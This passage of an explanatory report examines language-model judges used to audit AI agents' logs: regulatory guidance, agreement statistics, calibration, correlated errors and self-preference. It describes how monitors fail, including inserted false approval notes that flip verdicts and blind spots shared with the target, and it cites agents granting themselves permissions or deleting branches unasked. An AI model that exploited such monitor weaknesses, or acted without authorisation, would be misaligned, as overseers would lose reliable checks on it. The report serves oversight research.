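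One of the design measures is to have one language model review another's work. The FRC reasons that different models have different capabilities and biases, so a second model may notice what the first missed. It adds that even the same model can provide "meaningful review" if its instructions give it different priorities. This is fairly weak support for model judges, although their supporters could cite it as official acceptance. The FRC gives no figures for how many errors a second model catches, and it presents the technique as one safeguard among many, whereas in an audit of an AI agent it may be the main procedure.

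The FRC also accepts that it may be reasonable to tolerate more errors in a tool's output if the overall audit risk is still lower than with other procedures. In the running example, people who read 200 random sessions would expect to find about two bad ones. The judge finds 800 bad sessions but also raises 990 false alarms.

The drawback is that a procedure covering a whole population may be less conclusive about each item in it. Only 45% of the sessions that the judge flags are bad, so a flag alone doesn't show that a given session is bad. A person's careful reading of the transcript is usually much more conclusive. The FRC thinks it may be impossible to compare the persuasiveness of the two approaches quantitatively and leaves the comparison to professional judgment. That seems too pessimistic for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, because the auditor can estimate how often each verdict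 is wrong once people have labelled enough flagged and cleared sessions.

The guidance gives two worked examples about an imaginary audit firm. In the first, a language model summarises board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. The firm considered a lighter review but doubted that current models were consistent enough. In the second, a model looks for signs of risk in a company's contracts, another component turns these into scores, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Because nobody checks the model's work contract by contract by default, the firm treats the model's performance in testing as a good proxy for its performance in use.

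The second example is closer to the agent audit, but the model still only helps choose which contracts people will examine. A judge that clears 98,210 sessions does more, because those clearances are part of the case that the company stayed within its ceiling. The FRC allows for auditors relying on AI output as evidence, but neither example shows how much testing that would take.

Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, told ICAEW that the FRC had said too little about automation bias and about working with vendors. The lack of guidance on vendors matters more in AI audits, where the company under audit may also be the vendor of the model judge.

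### The international guides

The IAASB has so far chosen advice over new rules. In the second half of 2025, it held eight meetings on AI in auditing with 243 participants, including accountants, regulators and investors. Participants considered human oversight non-negotiable, even if AI systems eventually run audits from start to finish (IAASB, *Technology Quality Management Roundtables*, 2026). In December 2025, the board decided to write non-binding guidance, which it could publish and update more quickly than a standard. The decision rests on the working hypothesis that the existing quality management standards, with some extra support, could be a sound basis for managing the new risks (IAASB, *Technology Quality Management Workstream*).

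According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, the first guide, published on 11 November 2026, explains what an AI-enabled tool is, its life-cycle stages, how to assess the risks, and who is responsible for quality. The audit firm has some of that responsibility under a standard called ISQM 1, and each engagement team has some under ISA 220 (Revised). For a model judge, the firm might approve the model in general, while the team checks that it works on this agent's sessions. AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* recommends a similar division, with approval at firm level and again for specific uses on each engagement.

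Teams can also create their own tools, which the IAASB believes should meet the same quality standards as tools the firm has approved. An auditor who writes instructions for a model judge has arguably made such a tool, even if it is only a page of text.

The third guide, on use and oversight during an engagement, will matter most to an auditor who has a model judge's verdicts. The IAASB plans to publish it in April or May 2027, after a guide on what firms should do before deployment. A fourth, on monitoring tools while they are in use, should follow in July or August. The board warns in *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* that it may revise the first guide as it writes the others.

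### Who answers for the conclusion

The auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion, whichever category the model judge falls into. British and Irish accountancy bodies likewise said in a joint statement that AI tools do not diminish an accountant's personal responsibility, according to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*.

The FRC and the IAASB leave the hardest decisions to the auditor. The FRC sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases. It leaves the number and seriousness of tolerable errors, and the amount of human review, to professional judgment. The IAASB's guides introduce no new requirements. This flexibility makes sense for tools with many uses, but it means two auditors could follow the same guidance and reach different decisions about the same model judge.

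Readers of the audit report can assess such a decision only if the auditor records how it was made. The FRC accepts that auditors may document less about a tool if they check all its outputs against the original sources. In the running example, that would apply to the 1,790 flags if people read every flagged session, but not to the clearances. For those, the auditor should record the model version, the instructions, the test results and the highest acceptable error rate, preferably set before the test. The partner who signs the report cannot have read the 98,210 cleared sessions, so has to rely on what the firm knows about how often the judge is wrong.

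## How often do model judges agree with human reviewers?

To find out how often a model judge is wrong, researchers usually have people label some of the same cases and then compare the verdicts. Agreement ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance. This range is partly due to real differences between judges and tasks, and partly due to how researchers measure agreement. The most common measure can give a useless judge a very high score.

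### Agreement beyond chance

As the running example showed, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the truth slightly more often (99% of sessions) than the auditor's judge does (98.8%). *Cohen's kappa* (κ) separates the two by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags a case:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

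Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In the example, 1% of sessions are bad and the judge flags 1.79%. If it flagged sessions at random, it would correctly flag 0.01 × 0.0179, or 0.02%, of all sessions and correctly clear 0.99 × 0.9821, or 97.23%. Chance agreement is the sum, about 97.25%. Observed agreement is 98.81%, so kappa is (0.9881 − 0.9725) / (1 − 0.9725), or about 0.57. For the judge that never flags, observed and chance agreement are both 99%, so kappa is 0. The weak judge that catches only 22% of bad sessions agrees with the truth on 98.2% of all sessions, but its kappa is 0.19.

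Real data show the same problem. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested whether a memory of earlier interactions makes an assistant's responses less safe. One annotator and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, labelled the same 855 pairs of responses, written with and without the memory. In 775 cases, or 90.6%, they agreed on whether the memory had caused an unsafe response. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the annotator in 774. The real judge was much more useful, since it found all 81 cases the annotator had identified. But it also flagged 80 others, so it would have reported a rate of 18.8% where the annotator found 9.5%. Its kappa works out at 0.62, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and that researchers still use.

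In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 200 logs of coding agents and took the majority label. Their chosen judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched that label on 92.5% of logs for whether the agent had needlessly changed its computing environment, and on 93.5% for whether it had wasted resources. They call this strong agreement. But in their main tests, the same judge found each of these violations in fewer than 10% of runs for most combinations of agent, model and task, so a judge that never reported either violation might have agreed with the annotators about as often.

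A model judge can agree with a human reviewer less often than a constant answer would. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a 54-item pilot in which a small model matched the author's safety-risk labels 72.2% of the time. Answering "no risk" for every item would have matched 79.6% of them. The model missed all 11 items the author had labeled risky.

One weakness of kappa is that it changes with prevalence. If the judge in the running example kept its 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity but 10% of the sessions were bad, its kappa would rise from 0.57 to 0.83. A company that validates its judge on a test set with a high proportion of failures will therefore report a higher kappa than the same judge would get on ordinary logs. Kappa can also be 0 when the judge and human reviewers agree on most cases. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), both the judge and the human annotators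 found that agents almost never completed some types of task. Raw agreement on these tasks was above 87%, but kappa was 0 because there were hardly any successes to agree on.

An auditor can avoid both problems by asking for the sensitivity and specificity behind any agreement figure, along with the case counts.

### From chat preferences to agent logs

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked people and GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other. Model judges became popular largely because of this result.

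This result is weak evidence about how well model judges find rare failures. When each of two answers wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% agreement means a kappa of about 0.6. In the running example, chance agreement is 97%. A preference judge also only has to rank two given answers, while an audit judge has to notice one bad command in a long session.

Five studies from 2026 are closer to an audit. *LPS-Bench* covers agents that operate a computer, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* covers agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* examines whether agents stay within their stated authority. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* sorts agents' steps into types such as planning and reasoning. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, describes a joint exercise by government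 AI safety institutes on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

| Study | Cases and reviewers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *LPS-Bench* | 216 logs, two in-house annotators | The annotators agreed on 97.2%. The judge matched them on 96.2% of those. |
| *The Helpful Agent Problem* | 50 tasks, two of the authors, who settled their differences without seeing the judge's labels | Kappa of 0.83 to 0.97, depending on the question |
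| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 160 logs, each labelled by two of four annotators | The paired annotators agreed on 80.0%. The judge matched individual annotators 78.1% of the time. |
| Seah and colleagues | 156 tasks per agent in each of nine languages, staff of the institutes | One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41% |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | 56 steps from 8 logs, one annotator | Kappa of 0.11 to 0.43 for four types of step |

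Much of the variation in agreement seems to come from how concrete the question is. The annotators for *LPS-Bench* worked from written safety criteria for each case, and those for *The Helpful Agent Problem* recorded outcomes such as whether an agent carried out or refused a request. Whether a step counts as "reasoning" or "planning" is much more open to interpretation.

*iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, found the same contrast within a single judge. Measured against human graders, the judge made no errors on criteria about taps and swipes, but it was wrong on 13% to 16% of those about meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. In the running example, the company's claim depends on whether the user had allowed the agent to delete a branch, which is harder to judge than whether the agent deleted it.

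The 78.1% agreement with individual annotators in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* understates the judge's performance. The paired annotators disagreed with each other on 32 of the 160 logs, and the judge could match only one of them on each, so the highest agreement it could have reached was 90%. On the 128 logs where the annotators agreed, the judge matched them on 109, or 85.2%.

The institutes' results are the most worrying for auditors, since their judges had to recognise fraud and data leaks. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the agent had to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign. In others, the agent began to carry out a malicious request, then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers failed it for partial compliance, but judges sometimes passed it because the harm was incomplete. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across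 Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gaps in an earlier exercise with chatbots. The judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of responses in six of ten languages, with the highest rate, 18.9%, in Japanese. The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

Auditors can't assume that a judge will be lenient, however, since the one in *Remembering More, Risking More* was too strict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which checks chatbots' answers against human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and the fourth, ChatGPT, did the opposite. Another of the judges, Fanar, had a safety filter that stopped it from judging some cases, most of which involved answers that violated human rights. Dropping such cases from the count makes the target look better than it is.

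### Policies, reports and regulatory principles

Model judges can agree closely with human reviewers when they apply a written policy. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether chatbots follow the norms of research integrity. Three annotators labelled 997 responses, and two judges agreed with their majority label about 91% of the time, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.87. Agreement was lowest on covert prompts, both between the judges and the annotators and among the annotators. One of the judges, Claude Opus 4.7, returned no usable verdict for about 4.5% of all 21,600 responses. At that rate, 4,500 sessions in the running example would have no verdict, and only 501 more bad sessions would put the company over its ceiling.

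Checking a report against the underlying records is a more traditional audit task. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the numbers in papers written by AI research agents matched the agents' own result files. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same instructions, passages and candidate file entries as the human annotators. It accepted 95% of the supported claims, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.64, compared with 0.96 between two annotators on a subset of 48 claims.

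Most of the unsupported numbers existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment or measure, so a judge that looked for a plausible match could easily accept them. A simple matching program with no language model accepted only 7 of the 53, but it also confirmed only half of the supported claims. On claims not used to tune the program, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct. An auditor doing this kind of work may do better by combining a judge with ordinary software than by looking for a better judge.

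Regulatory principles are harder to apply than rules because they describe outcomes. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested judges on 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets. The best judge was right 96% of the time on whether a promotion was "fair, clear and not misleading", and 74% of the time on whether it would deliver good outcomes for customers. Sarkar told a language model which verdict each promotion should deserve, used that verdict as the correct label, and then had the same model act as the judge, so these figures don't measure agreement with independent reviewers.

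Sarkar's benchmark gave a more useful result on promotions doctored to fool the judge. These broke the good-outcomes principle but included added statements such as "Client can absorb a total loss", and the judge's accuracy on that principle fell from 74% to 27%. Like the warnings in the institutes' exercise, the added statements changed the verdict without changing the substance. An agent's log can contain similar text, such as a note that the user approved a deletion. Before relying on a judge, an auditor should test it on sessions where such a note is false.

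### Whether the judge's confidence means anything

Many judges can give a probability with each verdict. A judge is *well calibrated* if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is *expected calibration error*, which is calculated by grouping verdicts by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on larger groups.

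The confidence of Sarkar's judge was off by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. Sarkar corrected it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw confidence into corrected confidence. Fitting the curve to 20 labelled scenarios reduced the error on other scenarios to between 4 and 10 points. This result applies to ordinary promotions, and the correction may not hold for the doctored ones.

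Prevalence also affects whether a judge's confidence is calibrated. On a test set in which half the sessions are bad, nearly 99% of the running example's flags would be correct, compared with only 45% in the actual audit, where bad sessions are rarer. A judge calibrated on the test set would therefore be badly overconfident in the audit, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

An auditor can also use a judge's confidence to choose which sessions people should read first. Only the order matters for this, so a poorly calibrated judge may still be useful. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three small open models check their own answers to maths problems, and compared the models' stated confidence with a classifier trained on their internal activity. When people could review only 5% of the answers, ranking by the classifier caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage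 points more of the errors than ranking by stated confidence. In one case, the classifier caught 9.3 points more at the 5% limit even though a standard score for the whole ranking did not establish a difference between the two methods. An auditor who can read 5,000 of 100,000 sessions should therefore assess a ranking by how many errors its first 5,000 sessions contain, and ignore how well it orders the rest.

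### Running the same judge again

A language model may give different verdicts on the same case because it usually picks its words partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, deliberately making the test hard by choosing pairs of similar quality. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. About a third of the questions produced the same verdict every time, but for one question 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases.

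Other researchers report that judges are very stable, and both findings can be true. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored the same chatbot responses three times, and the average safety scores barely changed. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test of models for public-sector work, ran its judge ten times on 200 cases per task. The averages were stable enough to separate good models from poor ones, but not to separate models ranked next to each other.

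Individual errors partly cancel out in an average. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions are so borderline that the judge flags each with a probability of one half. Two runs would disagree on about 1,000 sessions, but their total counts would usually differ by no more than about 60. The totals are consistent enough for an auditor who needs only the overall rate, but one who plans to name particular sessions as incidents should run the judge several times on those sessions or have people read them.

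Stable verdicts may still be wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, the original judge of the research papers, gave the same answer in all four runs on 90% of the criteria. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions. It was also very consistent, but it passed 12 of the papers on research integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

The wording of the instructions also matters. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings with the same meaning, running each wording twice to separate its effect from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the study's threshold for a meaningful effect. The loss was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. It remained the largest after the researchers reduced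 the scale to two categories, so a yes-or-no question may not help much if the criterion is vague.

Adding examples to the instructions can raise or lower a judge's accuracy. In *DA-RAC* (2026), by Wu, Anand and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini picked the better of two answers 70% of the time without examples and 52% of the time with randomly chosen ones. A newer model, GPT-5.1, went from 73% to 76%. The test had only 50 items, and the correct choice was in the same position in all of them, so a judge that always picked that position would have scored 100%. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because of a similar flaw. An auditor can catch this flaw by calculating what a judge that always gave the same answer would score, before looking at the actual judge's result.

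### When the reviewers are wrong

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. Seah and colleagues conclude that models do not evaluate as well as people, but they measured this by counting disagreements with people, so their design could not have shown that a model judge was better than the human reviewers.

Human reviewers make mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had an annotator relabel 20 claims without seeing the original labels. The annotator changed five labels, each time to say that a number came from the wrong source, and had apparently missed these mismatches the first time. Vij and colleagues also report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Human reviewers may also be biased. In the MT-Bench votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, annotators chose the longer answer about 70% of the time.

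When logs are long, it is harder to tell whether the model judge or the human reviewer is right. In a study by Do and colleagues of whether coding agents had followed their instructions, three model judges agreed with the human label on only 69% to 72% of logs. The researchers think the models struggled to track everything the agent did. That is plausible, but the annotators had to follow the same logs, so human mistakes may explain some of the disagreements.

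When failures are rare, small human error rates can badly distort a judge's measured performance. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 sessions are bad, and reviewers catch 90% of the bad sessions and correctly clear 99.5% of the good ones. They would label 1,395 sessions as bad, 900 correctly and 495 by mistake. A perfect judge would flag only 900 of those 1,395, so its measured sensitivity would be about 65%. If reviewers and the judge tend to miss the same bad sessions, the judge instead looks better than it is.

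How researchers organise the review can also raise agreement. *DailySafe* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts with manual judgments on 300 interactions. After people had inspected the disagreements, 269 of the safety verdicts matched. Reviewers who recheck only their disagreements with the judge may correct some of their own mistakes, but they won't find any that the judge shares. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the reviewers did not see the judges' labels, which avoids this problem. Agreement was 82.5%, but the reviewers labelled only 40 messages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 92.5%.

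The rules don't settle some disagreements. The institutes' annotators differed on whether it is always unsafe for an agent to unblock a website, and whether it may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some marked hard cases "not applicable", while others forced them into pass or fail. Seah and colleagues left the "not applicable" cases out of their disagreement rates. This is reasonable for comparing judges, but in an audit those sessions still count towards the company's ceiling.

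### Judging the judge without a perfect answer key

One way to interpret a judge's agreement with people is to compare it with people's agreement with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, had six annotators label 30 responses each, covering 90 distinct responses. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71, and the kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.76. This suggests that the judge agreed with people about as well as another person would, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate gap.

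A stricter test is whether the model could replace one of the annotators. At least three people label the same cases. The researcher sets one person aside, measures how well that person's labels and the model's labels each match those of the remaining people, and repeats this for each person. The model passes if it does at least as well as most of the people it would replace. Some versions allow it to do slightly worse because its labels are much cheaper.

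This test works for common behaviours but can fail for rare ones. The reviewers described earlier catch 90% of bad sessions and clear 99.5% of good ones. If they make errors independently, two of them would agree on 98.8% of sessions. A judge that never flags anything would agree with each of them on 98.6%, so it would pass if the test allowed even a small shortfall. An auditor should run the test separately on sessions that at least one person labelled as bad. Passing would still show only that the judge is as good as the people in the test, who may all have missed the same incidents.

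Another approach allows for cases with more than one defensible verdict. Reviewers mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and the judge is wrong only if it gives one they ruled out. Suppose three of five reviewers object to an agent deleting its own temporary files, but all five agree that the rule could be read either way. A judge that clears the session would be wrong under a majority vote but not under this approach.

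This measures the judge more fairly, but the auditor still has to decide whether the company's claim is true. If reviewers agree that 0.8% of sessions are bad and find another 0.9% open to either verdict, the rate is between 0.8% and 1.7%. Even with a perfect judge, the auditor couldn't tell whether the company had stayed under 1.5%. Someone would have to make the rule more precise and have people label the disputed sessions again.

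## What if the judge and the target make the same mistakes?

Suppose an agent deletes a branch of a code repository because it has misread the user's instruction. A model judge that misreads the instruction in the same way will treat the deletion as permitted and clear the session. The judge's agreement with the agent adds almost no evidence that the session was fine, because the judge would have cleared it whether or not the user had allowed the deletion.

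Two models have *correlated errors* if they make mistakes on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. This is especially a problem in an audit, because the auditor is trying to find the target's mistakes.

### What a "clear" verdict is worth

A verdict is evidence only to the extent that the judge could have given a different one. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. For a "clear" verdict, it is the chance that the judge clears a bad session divided by the chance that it clears a good one:

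likelihood ratio of "clear" = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Multiplying the odds that a session is bad by this ratio gives the odds after the verdict. In the running example, the odds start at 1 to 99. The judge clears 20% of bad sessions and 99% of good ones, so the ratio for a "clear" verdict is 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2. That verdict cuts the odds about fivefold, to 1 to 490. For a flag, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.01, or 80, which raises the odds to 80 to 99. A verdict with a ratio of 1 would be worthless because it would leave the odds unchanged.

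Suppose 200 of the 1,000 bad sessions come from a blind spot that the judge shares with the agent. The judge catches only 20% of these, but 95% of the other 800. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, as with the short and long sessions earlier, but 160 of the 200 bad sessions it misses come from the shared blind spot. For these failures, a "clear" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81, so it lowers the odds of such a failure by only about a fifth.

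The judge's average accuracy is 98.8% with or without the blind spot, so you can't detect any of this from it. The average is also valid for only one mix of failures. Suppose 2,000 sessions are bad next quarter, 1,500 of them from the shared blind spot. The judge would flag 300 of those 1,500, 475 of the other 500 bad sessions and 980 good ones, for a total of 1,755. That is slightly fewer than the 1,790 flags in the original example, even though the number of bad sessions has doubled and the company's claim is now false.

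The mix could shift like this if the company used a similar judge to find failures and then trained the agent not to repeat them. Training would mostly remove failures the judge can detect. If training cut the 800 ordinary failures to 200 but left all 200 blind-spot failures, the judge would catch 230 of the remaining 400. Its sensitivity would drop from 80% to 57.5% even though the judge itself hadn't changed.

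### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. On data from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

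Using a judge from a different developer may help less than one would hope. On the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, while models agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

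This isn't a reason to choose a weak judge, since accurate models make fewer mistakes in total. But the mistakes they do make are more likely to be ones that an equally capable target also makes.

Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it sometimes marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target, using questions with known answers. By the same reasoning, an auditor can't assume that a judge's sensitivity on one company's agent will hold for another's.

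In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, with different definitions of observed and chance agreement. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, rather than only its top choice. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has k options, then

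chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both choose the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as unrelated models would, and it can't exceed 1. Suppose two models sort sessions into good and bad, and each is right 90% of the time with full confidence. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. If they actually agree on 94% of sessions, CAPA is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. They would both be wrong on 7% of sessions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

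Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions were correct. The researchers measured the similarity between judge and target on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for the target's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

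In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. An auditor relying on this judge would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The same paper compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, but newer ones also show signs of sharing mistakes. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families and found shared failures across developers, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

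### Testing a judge and a target for dependence

Two models may fail the same question only because it is hard. Kuai and colleagues allow for this by estimating each question's difficulty from how many of the other models failed it. They then predict how often each model in a pair would fail at that difficulty, and multiply the two probabilities to get how often both would fail if their errors were independent. For instance, if each model would fail 5% of easy questions, both should fail the same easy question only 0.25% of the time. If both fail 2% of the time, that is eight times as often as expected.

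The first index averages the excess joint failures, with more weight on easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising. The second measures how often two models that both fail choose the same wrong option, after adjusting for how often other models chose it.

The researchers calculated both indices on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, then checked whether they predicted the errors of three judges on 1,000 law and business questions. For each target, they measured how much more often the answers a judge accepted from it were wrong than the answers that judge accepted overall. The indices' rank correlations with this measure were 0.51 and 0.52. The plain correlation between two models' errors, which an auditor might try first, was almost unrelated to it, at 0.06.

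The first index also predicted judges' errors on a separate set of maths problems, but the result was significant for only one of the six weightings tried. The measure of judge error also depends on the target's accuracy. A weaker target gives the judge more wrong answers to accept, so more of its accepted answers will be wrong even if the judge is just as good at spotting mistakes. Some of the association may therefore reflect weak targets rather than shared blind spots.

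Shared errors also appear outside exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier work that puts the figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasts are an imperfect comparison because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this affects people's forecasts too.

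Unlike a model taking an exam, a judge reading an agent's transcript has a written rule to apply and may see what happened afterwards, such as a user complaining that a branch has disappeared. It could therefore catch mistakes that it would have made in the agent's place. But the judge must still interpret whether an instruction gave permission, and models with similar training may well interpret it similarly. The exam results are a good reason for an auditor to test for shared blind spots in coding sessions, but they don't measure how large those blind spots are.

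### Self-preference

A judge may also be lenient because it produced the text itself, or because something suggests that it did. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did. One likely cause of self-preference is that models can recognise their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also showed stronger self-preference.

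A judge that shares the target's error fails to detect the unauthorised action, whereas a judge with self-preference may detect it but score it less harshly. Hiding the author's name does not address shared error. It can reduce self-preference if the name sways the judge, although the writing style may still reveal the author.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a direct test of self-preference, which matters to Anthropic because it often uses Claude models to judge other Claude models. The researchers used transcripts of a weaker Claude model working as an agent. Some contained a known bad action, such as the model giving itself extra permissions. The researchers told each judge either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another leading model had, then asked for a safety score.

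Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when it was reminded in its instructions that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the label changed scores by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that the label alone has little effect on the stronger models, but we can learn very little from it about shared errors. A judge that overlooks a bad action will probably overlook it under either label, so its scores will barely differ between labels however many bad actions it misses. Since Anthropic knew which transcripts contained bad actions, the same transcripts could also be used to measure how many of those actions each judge catches. That measure might still overstate the judges' ability, because a weaker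 model's bad actions may be easier to spot than the target's.

Another check is to compare the judge with one from a different developer. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes rerunning a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. Staff examined this gap by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed although one had not engaged with the request. Reviewing disagreements can reveal errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that both share.

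### The experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method was expensive, and interest was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models have made code cheap. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

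In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had already tested heavily.

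The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistake about geometry without copying one another. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so choosing programs from different institutions did not guarantee different mistakes, just as choosing a judge and a target from different AI developers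 does not guarantee them now.

Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for shared mistakes, and both also fit model judges. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Similarly, training an agent against a judge's flags would leave the failures that the judge can't detect.

The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. The researchers said that N-version programming might still be useful, but concluded that it may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independence. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

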